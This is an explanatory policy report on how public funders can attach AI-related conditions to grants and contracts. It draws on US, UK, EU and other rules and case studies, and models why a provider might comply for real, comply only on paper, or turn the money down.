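# Funding conditions as a way to govern AI in contracted public services

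## How public money reaches service providers, and what a condition is

A funding condition is a duty that an organisation accepts in return for public money, beyond delivering the service that the money pays for. Governments pay charities, companies, schools, hospitals and local councils to run a large share of public services, and they have attached conditions to those payments for decades. In the United States, a hospital that takes federal money promises not to discriminate by race, and a school promises access for disabled pupils. Many of these organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI), and a funder can attach duties about that too, such as requiring staff to test a tool before they rely on it. Conditions on AI are few and new, and most of the evidence on whether conditions work comes from older ones on civil rights, accessibility and data protection.

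In this report, a *funder* is the public body that pays for a service, by grant or contract. A *provider* is the organisation that receives the money and delivers the service, and it may be public, charitable or commercial.

### One award and four organisations

Suppose a charity runs a homeless shelter in an American county and helps its residents find permanent housing. The example follows real funding rules. The money comes from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), whose Emergency Solutions Grants pay for shelters and related help. HUD pays the county, the county awards part of the money to the charity, and the charity spends some of its share on software.

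Two of the charity's software products use AI. One ranks people waiting for housing by a score based on their interview answers, and staff offer vacant places from the top of the list. A fault in this tool can keep someone out of a home. The other writes case notes by summarizing recordings of meetings between caseworkers and clients, and a fault there can put a false statement, about drug use for instance, into a record that later caseworkers will trust.

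The county is a pass-through body, which means it receives public money and awards part of it to others. Sometimes the money goes through a state first. The programme's rules in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, allow a state to pass the money to local governments or directly to nonprofit organisations.

Each link is a separate agreement, and each organisation has a legal relationship only with its neighbours. HUD has an agreement with the county, the county has one with the charity, and the charity has one with each software vendor. The government-wide rules for federal grants are in Part 200 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under the part of them in eCFR's *Post Federal Award Requirements* (2026), a federal agency has no direct legal relationship with organisations further down the chain, and its task is to monitor how the county oversees the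 charity.

Funders can soften that limit through the terms they write. The Department of Homeland Security's standard grant terms (DHS, 2026) require both direct and indirect recipients of its money to give it access to their records, facilities and staff.

### Grants and contracts

US law separates grants from purchases by their purpose. *Using procurement contracts* (U.S. Code, 2021) requires a federal agency to use a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire goods or services for the government's direct benefit or use. The next section (U.S. Code, 2021) requires a grant when the agency mainly wants to support a public purpose that a law authorises and does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. For example, an agency uses a contract to buy laptops for its staff but a grant to fund a shelter, because the shelter serves homeless people rather than the agency.

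A buyer specifies what it wants and can refuse a delivery that falls short. A grant-maker supports work that the recipient runs and leaves most daily decisions to the recipient, so much of its influence comes from the terms both sides accept at the start. A cooperative agreement works like a grant, but the agency takes a substantial part in the work. An agency that wanted to choose and test an AI tool with a provider would normally use one.

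Under Part 200, a county has to classify its agreement with the charity by its substance, even if it calls the agreement a contract. No single feature is decisive. Signs that an organisation is a *subrecipient*, and its money a *subaward*, include deciding who is eligible for help, making decisions about the programme, and having its results measured against the programme's goals. Signs that it is a *contractor* include selling similar goods to many buyers in a competitive market and supplying a product that is ancillary to the programme.

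Our charity is plainly a subrecipient, so the terms of HUD's award apply to it unless a rule or the award itself excludes them. The vendor is almost certainly a contractor, and a contractor does not take on the programme's rules just by signing the agreement. Any condition on AI is weakest at this point. The charity can promise that it has tested the ranking tool for bias, but the vendor, which knows how the tool produces its scores, has promised HUD nothing. To bind the vendor, the charity has to put the duty into its purchase contract, and as a small customer for a standard product it may not have the bargaining power to do so. The ranking tool also makes the distinction between subrecipient and contractor a little less clear, because a product that sets the order in which people get housing comes close to determining who receives help.

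A funder can extend a duty to contractors by requiring the recipient to get their commitment to comply. For example, DHS has a term on cooperation with immigration officials. Before giving subrecipients or contractors any of the award, the recipient must require them to certify that they will comply with that term.

### Kinds of condition

Conditions differ in what they govern and how widely they apply. Administrative conditions govern how a provider handles and accounts for the money, while programmatic conditions govern how it runs the service. Cross-cutting conditions apply to all or most public awards, whatever their purpose, while programme-specific conditions apply to one programme.

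| | Administrative | Programmatic |
|---|---|---|
| **Cross-cutting** | Keep records that show what each award paid for | Do not exclude anyone because of race, colour or national origin |
| **Programme-specific** | Match the homelessness grant with money or contributions from other sources | Use the area's shared system for assessing homeless people |

The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, also describes a narrower kind of condition in *Conditioning Federal Grant Awards* (2025). An agency sets these conditions for a single recipient, often because it regards that recipient as high-risk.

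The Office of Justice Programs, the grant-making arm of the US Justice Department, expects to put the same 29 cross-cutting conditions into virtually all its awards for the 2026 financial year (OJP 2026). They range from civil rights law to an encouragement to ban texting while driving. None of the headings mentions AI, but some of the duties still cover AI tools. Recipients and subrecipients that handle personal information must have written procedures for a data breach, which must include telling the office within 24 hours. If the charity held a Justice Department award and the vendor of its notes tool leaked the recordings, that duty would apply, though having written procedures wouldn't ensure that the charity could follow them.

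Programme-specific conditions can govern more closely how a service is run. Section 576.400 of HUD's rules, as republished on the website CustomsMobile, requires every project with Emergency Solutions money to use the shared assessment system once the area's homelessness planning body has developed one. Services for victims of violence may opt out of that system. Screening and referral must also follow written standards, so a funded charity is not free to rank people however it likes. A condition on AI ranking that bound only the charity would miss the bodies that write the standards and run the shared system, which may have more say over who gets housed.

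### The life of an award

Many federal grants begin with a competition. The agency publishes a funding notice (in US terms, a notice of funding opportunity) that describes the funding, who can apply and how the agency will choose. Under eCFR's *Uniform Administrative Requirements, Cost Principles, and Audit Requirements for Federal Awards* (2026), agencies should normally leave a notice open for at least 60 days and should consider whether applicants must meet a requirement when they apply or only once they receive an award. For AI, agencies could ask for test results with the application or for a promise to test later. HUD distributes Emergency Solutions Grants by formula, so in the running example any competition takes place at the county level, among local charities.

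After receiving applications for a competitive award, the agency reviews the merit of each proposal and assesses the risk that each applicant poses. The risk assessment covers the applicant's finances, management systems, record on earlier awards, audit findings and ability to carry out the requirements.

The applicant also signs an assurance, a promise to obey the conditions. DHS recipients do this on a standard government form. At the Office of Justice Programs, the official who accepts the award adopts every assurance as if he or she had signed it personally. Materially false statements can lead to prosecution or to civil penalties under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The signature gives the funder legal grounds to act against the provider, but it doesn't show that the provider follows the conditions, because the charity's director can sign without anyone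 having checked either AI tool.

The award document then sets the terms, some of them by reference to longer lists on the agency's website. Part 200 allows agencies to impose legally binding requirements only through rules that the public has had a chance to comment on, or through award terms that the law permits. If HUD posted advice on good use of AI on its website, the advice would bind nobody until a rule or an award incorporated it. The agency also cannot add a duty on its own partway through an award, because the agreement is a binding contract and, as the Congressional Research Service notes, both parties must agree to an amendment.

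Once the charity starts receiving the money, the county has to monitor it. The county must judge the risk that the charity will break the rules, review its financial and performance reports, and see that it corrects serious problems. The county should also consider whether the charity has new or substantially changed systems, and a newly bought AI tool fits that description well. Site visits and training are optional. Auditors also check larger recipients. None of the mandatory steps requires the county to examine how software behaves, so its only evidence that the charity is meeting an AI condition could be a sentence in a report.

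### When a provider breaks a condition

Part 200 gives funders a ladder of remedies. HUD can use it against the county, and the county against the charity.

The mildest measure, in section 200.208, is an extra condition on a single recipient. The funder can pay in arrears instead of in advance, withhold the next phase until it has evidence of acceptable performance, ask for more detailed reports, monitor more closely, require the recipient to get technical help, or require prior approval for certain decisions. It must first explain the condition, the reason for it, what the recipient must do to have it removed, the time allowed and how to ask for reconsideration. It must lift the condition promptly once the recipient has fixed the problem. If the county found that the charity had never tested its ranking tool, it could require approval of each new version until the charity produced a sound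 test.

When the funder decides that extra conditions cannot cure the problem, it may turn to the heavier remedies in eCFR's *Remedies for noncompliance* (2026):

- It can withhold payments temporarily, until the recipient takes corrective action.
- It can disallow costs, which means refusing to pay for all or part of the activity that broke the rules. For the notes tool that might be the subscription fee. For the ranking tool it could extend to the staff time spent placing people from the list.
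- It can suspend or terminate the award, wholly or in part.
- It can refuse further money for the project, or start proceedings to bar the recipient from federal awards in general. A county can only recommend such a bar to the federal agency.

Under Part 200, a funder must start with extra conditions. After that it may choose any of the heavier remedies, but it doesn't have to use one. HUD's own programme rules are stricter. Under section 576.501 (also on CustomsMobile), a county that finds a charity out of compliance has to act, and HUD can cut the county's grant, make it repay money or attach conditions to its next grant. HUD therefore puts pressure on the charity indirectly, by putting the county's own funds at risk.

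The other remedies carry weight because the funder can terminate the award, though termination is not always a penalty. Under eCFR's *Termination* (2026), a funder may end an award because the recipient broke its terms or, where the law and the award allow, because the award no longer serves the programme's goals or the agency's priorities. A charity that kept every promise could still lose its money, which weakens the link between complying and being paid. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rewrite of the rules that would widen agencies' discretion here, but Congress has blocked it until December 11, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). A federal agency that ends an award for a serious breach must also record the termination in SAM.gov, the government's database of award recipients, once the recipient's chances to appeal have run out.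 That duty falls on federal agencies, so a county that dropped the charity would not have to record it.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no single rulebook as broad as Part 200. Ministers pay many grants to English councils under section 31 of the Local Government Act 2003, which lets them set conditions on how a council uses the money and when it must repay it. They attach few conditions to some of these grants and ring-fence others for a stated purpose. Under the Cabinet Office's standard for government grants, departments giving grants to charities and companies should use a written agreement that defines eligible spending.

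Councils and health bodies also buy many of their services by contract. An English homelessness charity often wins its work through a council tender, and its duties are then set out in the contract's terms and specification, which the council can enforce like any other customer. A condition that a ministry placed on the council would apply to the charity only if the council wrote it into that contract. Health care comes closer to the American cross-cutting condition, because NHS commissioners must use the NHS Standard Contract for most services outside primary care and cannot change its national terms locally.

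### The question

In both countries, the question is whether the condition makes the provider act differently than it would have with the same money and no condition.

Suppose the county requires a caseworker to check every AI-written note before it enters a client's file. Caseworkers who read the notes and correct them are really complying, while those who just tick a box marked "reviewed" and carry on as before are complying only on paper. The county could not tell the two apart by counting ticks.

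Even when staff do check notes, the condition might not be the reason. The charity may already have had careful staff who checked them. The grant may have paid for an extra caseworker who had time to check. Privacy law may have required it anyway. Some charities may also have declined the money because of the condition, so the funded group may look careful mainly because less careful charities stayed out. Good evidence therefore requires observing practice rather than paperwork. It also requires comparing providers under a condition with similar providers that received similar money without one, or following both groups from before the condition began.

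## The AI conditions that funders set today

The best count of AI conditions comes from the United States. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) searched 40,514 federal funding notices and found nine with explicit limits on AI. One American health care rule goes much further and applies to almost every US hospital. Apart from that rule, the US government has mostly regulated the AI that its own agencies buy or run, not the AI that providers use with public money.

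### What US funding notices ask for

Dan Bateyko and Karen Levy, of Cornell University, collected notices that federal agencies posted between 2009 and 2024 on Grants.gov, the government's website for grant competitions. They left out defence and intelligence agencies and kept only complete notices. They searched the text for 13 terms, such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", taken from the government's definitions of AI. The search found 633 notices. After reading these and discarding irrelevant mentions, the researchers had 407 left, about 1% of the total.

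Most of the 407 notices offered funding for AI directly. Of these, 124 were for research on AI, 108 for teaching and training, 60 for creating or using AI tools, and six for partnerships with business. In the other 109, the agency was paying for something else and suggested AI as a way of doing it. One HUD notice, for example, suggested using machine learning to identify tenants at risk of eviction.

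Bateyko and Levy also looked for settings that resemble "high-impact" uses, the US government's term for AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and found 25 notices. In 2016 the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, invited projects to predict which people on probation or parole would reoffend, and to intervene. An Education Department programme gave priority to applicants who would use AI to meet the needs of disabled pupils. Bateyko and Levy treat the 25 as cases to investigate, because a notice doesn't show what a recipient will build or buy.

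Only nine notices had explicit conditions on AI. Some asked applicants to disclose something about their AI, and others discouraged or banned its use. The paper gives these examples:

| Funder | Condition |
|---|---|
| Department of Energy, 2024 | Describe the AI methods and the staff responsible for them |
| Department of Health and Human Services, 2024 | Show familiarity with federal principles for safe and responsible AI |
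| National Institute of Justice, 2018 | Hand over prototypes of tools against human trafficking at the end of the award, for outside audit |
| Library of Congress | Do not use generative AI to produce project materials, apart from routine jobs such as spellchecking |
| National Endowment for the Humanities | Preferably do not use generative AI in media projects |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2024 | No money for "black box" methods, such as machine learning, in treating water pollution |
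| State Department, human rights bureau | No programmes focused on AI without a clear strategic use for human rights |
| State Department, expertise on Eastern Europe | No AI-based projects |

Most of these conditions govern what an applicant writes in a proposal or produces with the grant. The National Institute of Justice went furthest by having an outside examiner assess the tool itself, though only after the award ended. None of the examples requires a provider to test a tool before staff use it on clients. The State Department said it banned AI projects in the Eastern Europe programme because it had no expert who could evaluate them. When a funder has nobody who can judge a test, a ban is the easiest AI condition to write.

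The figure of nine out of 407 exaggerates the neglect, because more than half of the notices funded research or teaching, where there may be no client to protect. The study probably also misses some conditions. Agencies don't have to upload the full text of a notice to Grants.gov, and the study doesn't include the two largest research funders, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. The researchers counted a general rule on data or privacy only if the agency had tied it to AI. They also didn't search for "facial recognition", so they would have missed a notice that banned it without mentioning AI.

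The study covers only grants for which the agency chooses the winners, so it excludes the formula grants that fund our charity's shelter. Bateyko and Levy read notices but did not follow recipients, so their work doesn't show whether the nine conditions changed anything. They also looked for AI conditions in 22 agencies' plans for managing their own AI. Two of the plans mentioned grants, both in passing.

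### Cameras in public housing

One HUD grant programme started with no AI condition, drew a public complaint, and now has a ban. The Emergency Safety and Security Grants give about $10 million a year to local housing authorities, which run public housing, for equipment such as doors, lighting and cameras. *Eyes on the poor* (MacMillan, 2023), a Washington Post investigation, reports on 41 authorities that had bought cameras with a HUD grant. Eleven had systems that could recognise faces, and six planned to use that feature.

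In Steubenville, Ohio, the housing authority applied for the money because of gang shootings and rising drug overdoses. It then also used the cameras to enforce leases. In two eviction cases, a judge saw footage of minor incidents, a man spitting in a hallway and a woman taking a cart from the laundry room, though the authority said it had also considered other problems. Officials in Scott County, Virginia, uploaded photographs of everyone they had barred from public housing, and their 80 cameras compared each passer-by with those photographs. By the time of the report, the system had made one match, which was correct.

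A HUD spokeswoman said the agency had never intended the grants to be used to punish tenants for breaking their leases, but that this use was "not a violation of the grant terms". The cameras did not always help tenants as promised, either. In the interview *How surveillance cameras are being used to punish public housing residents* (Desjardins and Corkery, 2023), MacMillan said that residents who asked for footage of a theft were often told it wasn't available.

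HUD acted after the Post had shown it the evidence but before the story ran. On 21 April 2023 it barred future recipients from spending the security grants on "automated surveillance and facial recognition technology". A month later two members of Congress, Maxine Waters and Ayanna Pressley, asked for a ban on facial recognition surveillance throughout public and HUD-assisted housing, as Tech Brew's *House reps ask HUD to end use of facial-recognition tech* (2023) describes. A year later, in its *Written Testimony of the Department of Housing and Urban Development* (2024) to the US Commission on Civil Rights, HUD confirmed that its ban still covered only the security grants and that it was exploring similar limits elsewhere. HUD opened the 2025 round of the grants under the 2023 notice, according to *HUD Accepting Applications for FY 25 Public Housing Emergency Safety and Security*, a bulletin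 from PHADA, an association of housing authority directors.

The ban doesn't affect cameras that authorities already owned, and an authority can easily buy the same system with other money. The authority in New Bedford, Massachusetts, for example, paid for its cameras from its ordinary budget. Its staff used software to pull up every movement near one tenant's front door over several months, to prove that her former husband was living with her. The ban also doesn't cover the use of ordinary footage in eviction cases, which is the practice that cost people their homes. A condition on how the cameras may be used, such as a duty to use them only against crime, would have addressed that.

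HUD would also struggle to detect violations of the ban. It told the Commission that it kept no list of authorities that use facial recognition and that the authorities do not share surveillance data with the department. An authority may get the technology without choosing it. The cameras in Steubenville and Scott County came from Verkada, which sells its entry-level package with facial recognition already installed, so the invoice may not list the feature separately. HUD also did not define the banned technologies.

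Two other approaches in MacMillan's report had a more direct effect than the funding rule. Verkada switched the feature off for customers in Illinois and Texas, where companies had recently faced cases over collecting biometric data without consent. Elsewhere, new customers only have to tick a box confirming that they follow local law. In Charlottesville, Virginia, officials met residents before installing cameras, heard that they disliked the idea of staff watching for lease violations, and promised not to use the system that way, though no HUD condition required them to.

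### Why federal AI rules leave out grants

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets policy for federal agencies, wrote the main American rules on government AI. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) required agencies to follow minimum practices whenever they used AI that affects the public's rights or safety. During the consultation, a few commenters asked OMB to extend these practices to state and local governments that run federally funded programmes, including by adding conditions to awards. OMB declined. Its reply to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), put federal financial assistance, the legal category that includes grants, outside the memo's scope, citing the two laws and the executive order behind the memo,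 which deal with agencies' own use of AI.

That legal explanation is incomplete. Bateyko and Levy point out that the same executive order also led to a biosecurity policy that did put risk controls on grant funding. The policy asked researchers with federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. A similar condition on AI could require charities to buy only from vendors that publish test results, which would put indirect pressure on the vendors.

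M-24-10 left agencies free to apply its practices to grants, but Bateyko and Levy found little sign that agencies had. They mention one exception from just after their study period. In January 2025 the National Institute of Justice offered money to evaluate AI in criminal justice and required applicants to identify the risks their own use of AI could pose to safety and rights.

In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which still does not cover grants. It applies to AI that agencies develop, use or acquire, or that others develop, use or acquire on their behalf. The law firm Wiley's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* (2025), lists the effects that make AI high-impact, including effects on access to housing, education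 and critical government services. For high-impact uses, an agency must assess the likely impact, test the AI before deployment, monitor it afterwards and consult the people affected. An agency that cannot adequately reduce the risks must stop using the AI.

If HUD itself ran our charity's ranking tool, it would probably have to test the tool before anyone relied on its scores, because the tool affects access to housing. But neither memo requires the charity to test the same software when it uses HUD's money to rank the same people.

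*Blank Checks for Black Boxes* (2025), a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes to close this gap by adding an AI risk assessment to the government-wide grant rules, which agencies would carry out before making an award. Applicants would also have to disclose planned uses of AI, with more detail for risky settings and little for routine ones. The memo acknowledges that heavy requirements could put off good applicants and that agencies may not have the staff to monitor AI once they have paid out the money. It also notes that senators have criticised the Justice Department's oversight of predictive policing grants, so the problem isn't confined to HUD.

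### What the government asks for when it buys AI

Federal buyers have more detailed rules. M-25-22, the companion to M-25-21, tells agencies how to acquire AI. According to the law firm Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies* (2025), the memo is meant to keep the market competitive, track how well the AI performs and manage its risks. M-26-04, which OMB issued in December 2025, directs agencies to include contract terms that require large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

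The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, has turned this kind of policy into contract language. In autumn 2026 it issued the latest version of its AI clause as a "class deviation", which contracting officers can use before formal rulemaking, effective 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the main terms. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. It must report within seven days any material change that makes the model more biased, less safe or less accurate. The government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend use of the model at any time.

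Wiley's alert on the final text, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), adds that a contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours and pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, deploy or operate a model that processes government data. These duties are much firmer than anything in the nine funding notices. The clause also gives the buyer a right to test the product, which a funder that only receives a provider's reports doesn't have.

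Even so, the clause would do little for people who use contracted services. It applies when the government buys AI, but normally not when a contractor uses AI only inside its own business. If a company with a federal contract to run a helpline sorted callers with an internal AI tool, the clause would not apply unless the contracting officer decided otherwise. The clause also covers only language models. It could apply to software like our charity's notes tool if an agency bought it, but probably not to a ranking tool that calculates a score from interview answers.

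The dispute over earlier drafts was about who should be responsible for a model that someone else made, which is also the charity's problem with its vendors. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the software company Palantir objected to being responsible for third-party models it couldn't control. The chipmaker Nvidia argued that the draft put duties on publishers of open models who might never see any government data. GSA made concessions in the final version, which puts the duties on subcontractors that handle government data and requires the main contractor to make its "best efforts" to vet them. If the federal government had to compromise with these companies, a small charity is unlikely to get better terms on its own.

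### The health care rule

The closest thing to a general AI condition on public money is section 92.210 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in May 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in any health programme if any part of it receives federal financial assistance. The rule covers nearly every hospital and many clinics, nursing homes and insurers because they receive money from Medicare or Medicaid, the big public health insurance programmes. It applies even to providers that have not won a competitive grant or received money for AI.

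The rule governs "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tools, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions. It covers paper charts for estimating risk as well as machine-learning models. When HHS issued the rule, it explained that tools for purposes such as scheduling or stock control are not covered.

Providers have three duties:

- They must not discriminate through their use of these tools.
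- They must make reasonable efforts, on a continuing basis, to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from its use.

The duties to identify and mitigate took effect on 1 May 2025. A hospital with software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis would first need to find out whether age or sex is among the inputs. If so, the rule lets the hospital choose how to respond, for example by comparing the software's accuracy across groups, training staff to question its alerts, or replacing it. When HHS judges whether a provider's efforts were reasonable, it can consider the provider's size and resources, what the developer told the provider, and whether the provider used the tool as the developer intended and had a process for evaluating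 tools.

The duty to identify depends on what goes into a tool, so it can miss tools that produce biased results without using any of the listed characteristics. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used commercial tool that left race out. The tool predicted patients' future costs and treated the prediction as a measure of medical need. The health system spent less on Black patients, so the tool underestimated their need, and they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The general ban on discrimination could still apply to such a tool, but a hospital that checked only the inputs would have no reason to examine it further.

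The rule also doesn't require a hospital to send test results to anyone. The hospital signs an assurance that it will comply, and HHS's Office for Civil Rights can investigate, often after a complaint. A hospital that does nothing to comply may go unnoticed unless a patient suspects that a tool affected their care, and patients rarely know which tools their doctors use.

Section 92.210 is still in force, although a federal court in Mississippi struck down other provisions of the regulation in October 2025 to the extent that they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. In June 2026 HHS published a notice in the Federal Register that lists the affected provisions and confirms that the rest remain in force. Section 92.210 is not on the list.

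Surveys give some idea of what hospitals were doing before the duties began. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 national survey. About 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, but only 44% had checked for bias in the same way. Hospitals with stronger finances were more likely to run these checks. In the federal government's analysis of the 2024 survey, roughly four in five hospitals using the models evaluated them for accuracy and three in four for bias.

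It is unclear whether the rule caused that rise. Both surveys came before the duty began in May 2025, although hospitals knew about it by mid-2024 and some may have prepared early. Hospitals were also reporting on themselves, and a "yes" could mean anything from a full study to a short meeting with the vendor. The link with finances matters more for the design of conditions, because it suggests that a hospital with little money may fail to test its tools even if it wants to comply.

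### States and other countries

Illinois lawmakers proposed in 2024 to require applicants for state grants to disclose their use of AI, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests watching such experiments. The US federal government, however, has used its funding to press states to drop their own AI laws.

In England, AI rules for schools and hospitals come mainly from guidance and technical standards rather than conditions on particular payments. In January 2025 the Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI products in schools, such as filtering harmful content and monitoring pupils' use. They are mostly written for the companies that make the products, but schools can use them as a checklist when buying one.

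The National Health Service has an older standard on clinical risk, DCB0160. An organisation that introduces health software must have a qualified clinician oversee an assessment of how the software could harm patients. The standard applies to an AI tool that writes consultation notes as it does to any other health software, though it was not written for AI. It is stricter than most of the American funding notices because the organisation must consider the hazards of a particular product in the place where staff will use it.

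UK government buyers can also ask bidders whether they will use AI to deliver a service. A 2024 Cabinet Office procurement note provides sample questions, which departments can choose whether to use. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has published model contract clauses for suppliers that use AI to deliver a service, as well as for those that sell AI systems. Both approaches cover the internal use of AI that GSA's clause normally leaves out.

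Canada and Australia, much like OMB, began by setting rules for government departments' own use of AI. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before they automate a decision about the public. Australia's policy on AI in government, which took effect in September 2024, requires federal agencies to name an accountable official and publish a statement on how they use AI. A grant from one of these departments does not by itself bring a charity under these rules, even if the charity makes similar decisions.

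### The EU's duty on private providers

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI. This duty depends on the service an organisation provides, whoever pays for it. The Act's preamble gives education, health care, social services and housing as examples of public services, so a charity running a shelter for a city council could have the same duty as the council.

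The duty applies only to AI that the Act classes as high-risk, which includes systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services. If our charity worked in an EU country, its ranking tool could well count as high-risk. Its notes tool probably would not, although errors in the notes can harm clients too.

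The assessment has to describe:

- how the organisation will use the system, and for how long and how often
- who is likely to be affected, and what specific harm they could suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The organisation must then send the results to the national authority that supervises the AI market, using a standard questionnaire. This creates an outside record that the American health rule lacks. The organisation still judges its own risks, and no one has to approve its answers before the system goes into use. In similar cases, it may also rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's developer. That would spare a small charity much of the work, but the charity could end up copying the developer's answers.

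Nobody can yet say how organisations will respond, because the EU has postponed the duty. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the start date for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, European funders can still ask for such an assessment in their own grant agreements and contracts.

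## Why a provider might comply, comply on paper or turn the money down

A provider can respond to an AI condition by changing its practice, by producing the papers the condition asks for while carrying on as before, or by turning the money down. Funders hope for a change in practice. Their case for expecting one rests on five premises:

1. The demand is lawful and clear.
2. The provider needs the money.
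3. The funder can see a breach.
4. The funder will act on a breach that it sees.
5. Documents alone will not satisfy the funder.

All five have to hold together. A county that spots every breach and acts on none gives our charity no reason to change.

### Where the case can fail

Clear demands are often the easiest to meet on paper. US special education law makes both clear and vague demands, as Pasachoff (2014) points out in *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes*. It entitles disabled children to a "free appropriate public education" without defining the phrase, but it lists in detail the steps a school must take when it meets parents. A school can be certain that it held the meeting on time without knowing whether the child's education is appropriate. A county writing an AI condition has the same problem. "Send us a bias test by 1 March" is clear, but a worthless test would satisfy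 it. "Make sure the ranking tool is fair" is closer to what the county wants, but it leaves the charity to decide what fairness means. A provider may also delay complying if it expects a court to strike the condition down.

A provider that needs the money has a reason to do what it takes to keep it, which may be less than full compliance. The funder may also depend on the provider. If a charity runs the only shelter in a county, the county can hardly drop it, and both sides know that. Providers with less at stake can turn the money down. When a court ordered the District of Columbia to meet the conditions of a federal grant for homeless children in the 1990s, the city stopped taking the grant.

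Detecting a breach may be the hardest part with AI, because the funder first has to know that the tool exists. City & State (2026), a New York politics magazine, reported that the state comptroller had found that New York City still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its own agencies use. A funder would have to collect this information from hundreds of separate organisations. The Federation of American Scientists notes that audits typically look for fraud and financial mistakes, so they won't help much. An auditor could confirm that the charity paid for its notes tool without learning whether anyone reads the notes.

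Even when funders see a breach, they seldom take money away. Pasachoff, a law professor at Georgetown University, lists the usual explanations: cutting funds hurts the people the grant serves, federal agencies hesitate to punish states, grant offices exist to give money out and have few staff, and politicians intervene. Providers notice this reluctance. The political scientist V. O. Key, whom Pasachoff cites, observed in 1937 that the threat of losing funds weakens when the funder tolerates breaches that seem to deserve that penalty. According to the Federation of American Scientists, agencies recover money over procedural faults but almost never withhold it over the substance of a programme. A provider could reasonably conclude that keeping its paperwork in order matters more than how it runs the service.

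Finally, the funder may be content with documents. Grants officers have to show their managers and auditors that they monitored each award, and a file of signed reports lets them do that easily. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) analysed US federal job discrimination cases in which judges showed similar trust, inferring from an employer's policies and procedures that it did not discriminate, without examining whether those policies worked. Judges hear from lawyers on both sides, whereas a grants officer reading a bias test usually hears only from the provider.

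### A simple model

The premises about money, detection and action can be put into one comparison. A provider that cares only about cost will choose real over paper compliance when:

*extra cost of real compliance < (chance that a check tells the two apart) × (chance that the funder then acts) × (loss to the provider)*

The right-hand side is the expected loss from complying only on paper. Suppose the county requires the charity to test its ranking tool and fix any problems the test finds. Doing so properly costs $25,000 in staff time and expert help, while a consultant's standard report, which nobody at the charity will use, costs $2,000. Real compliance therefore costs $23,000 more. The table applies illustrative figures to two counties.

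| | County with weak checks | County with strong checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a check tells real from paper compliance | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that the county then acts | 5% | 95% |
| Loss to the charity | $500,000 (whole grant) | $50,000 (withheld payment) |
| Expected loss from paper compliance | $2,500 | $23,750 |
| Cheaper choice | Paper | Real |

The county with strong checks gets real compliance while threatening a tenth as much money. The other county could not solve its problem with a bigger threat, because real compliance would be worthwhile only if the provider stood to lose $4.6 million, over nine times the grant. But even in the county with strong checks, real compliance is only $750 cheaper than paper compliance. If the chance of detection there fell from 50% to 48%, paper compliance would be cheaper.

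Mistaken penalties also weaken the incentive to do the work. Suppose the strong county's check catches 50% of paper compliers but wrongly fails 10% of charities that did the work. Doing the work then lowers a charity's chance of failing by only 40 percentage points, and the expected loss it avoids falls to $19,000. A 20% chance that the county will cancel the award for reasons unrelated to compliance has the same effect. In both cases the charity would be better off buying the consultant's report.

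The model can also show when a provider will refuse the money. Suppose the grant leaves the charity $15,000 better off after paying for the service. Under the weak county, paper compliance costs it $4,500 in fees and expected losses, so it takes the grant. Under the strong county, its cheapest option costs $25,000, so it should decline. Stricter checking can therefore increase both real compliance and refusals, and small providers are the most likely to leave. Adding $25,000 to every grant would keep the charity in the programme, but it wouldn't lead the charity to choose real compliance, because the charity would receive the extra money either way. To change that choice, the county would have to reimburse actual testing costs.

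This picture of why organisations behave as they do is deliberately narrow. Many caseworkers would read an AI-written note before filing it whatever the funder did, because their professional training tells them to. A charity may also care about its reputation with clients, donors and other funders, which would make a public finding against it more damaging than the withheld payment. Both make real compliance more likely. But if the charity can't find anyone competent to test its tool, no penalty will produce a good test, and a larger one may only lead it to buy a more impressive report.

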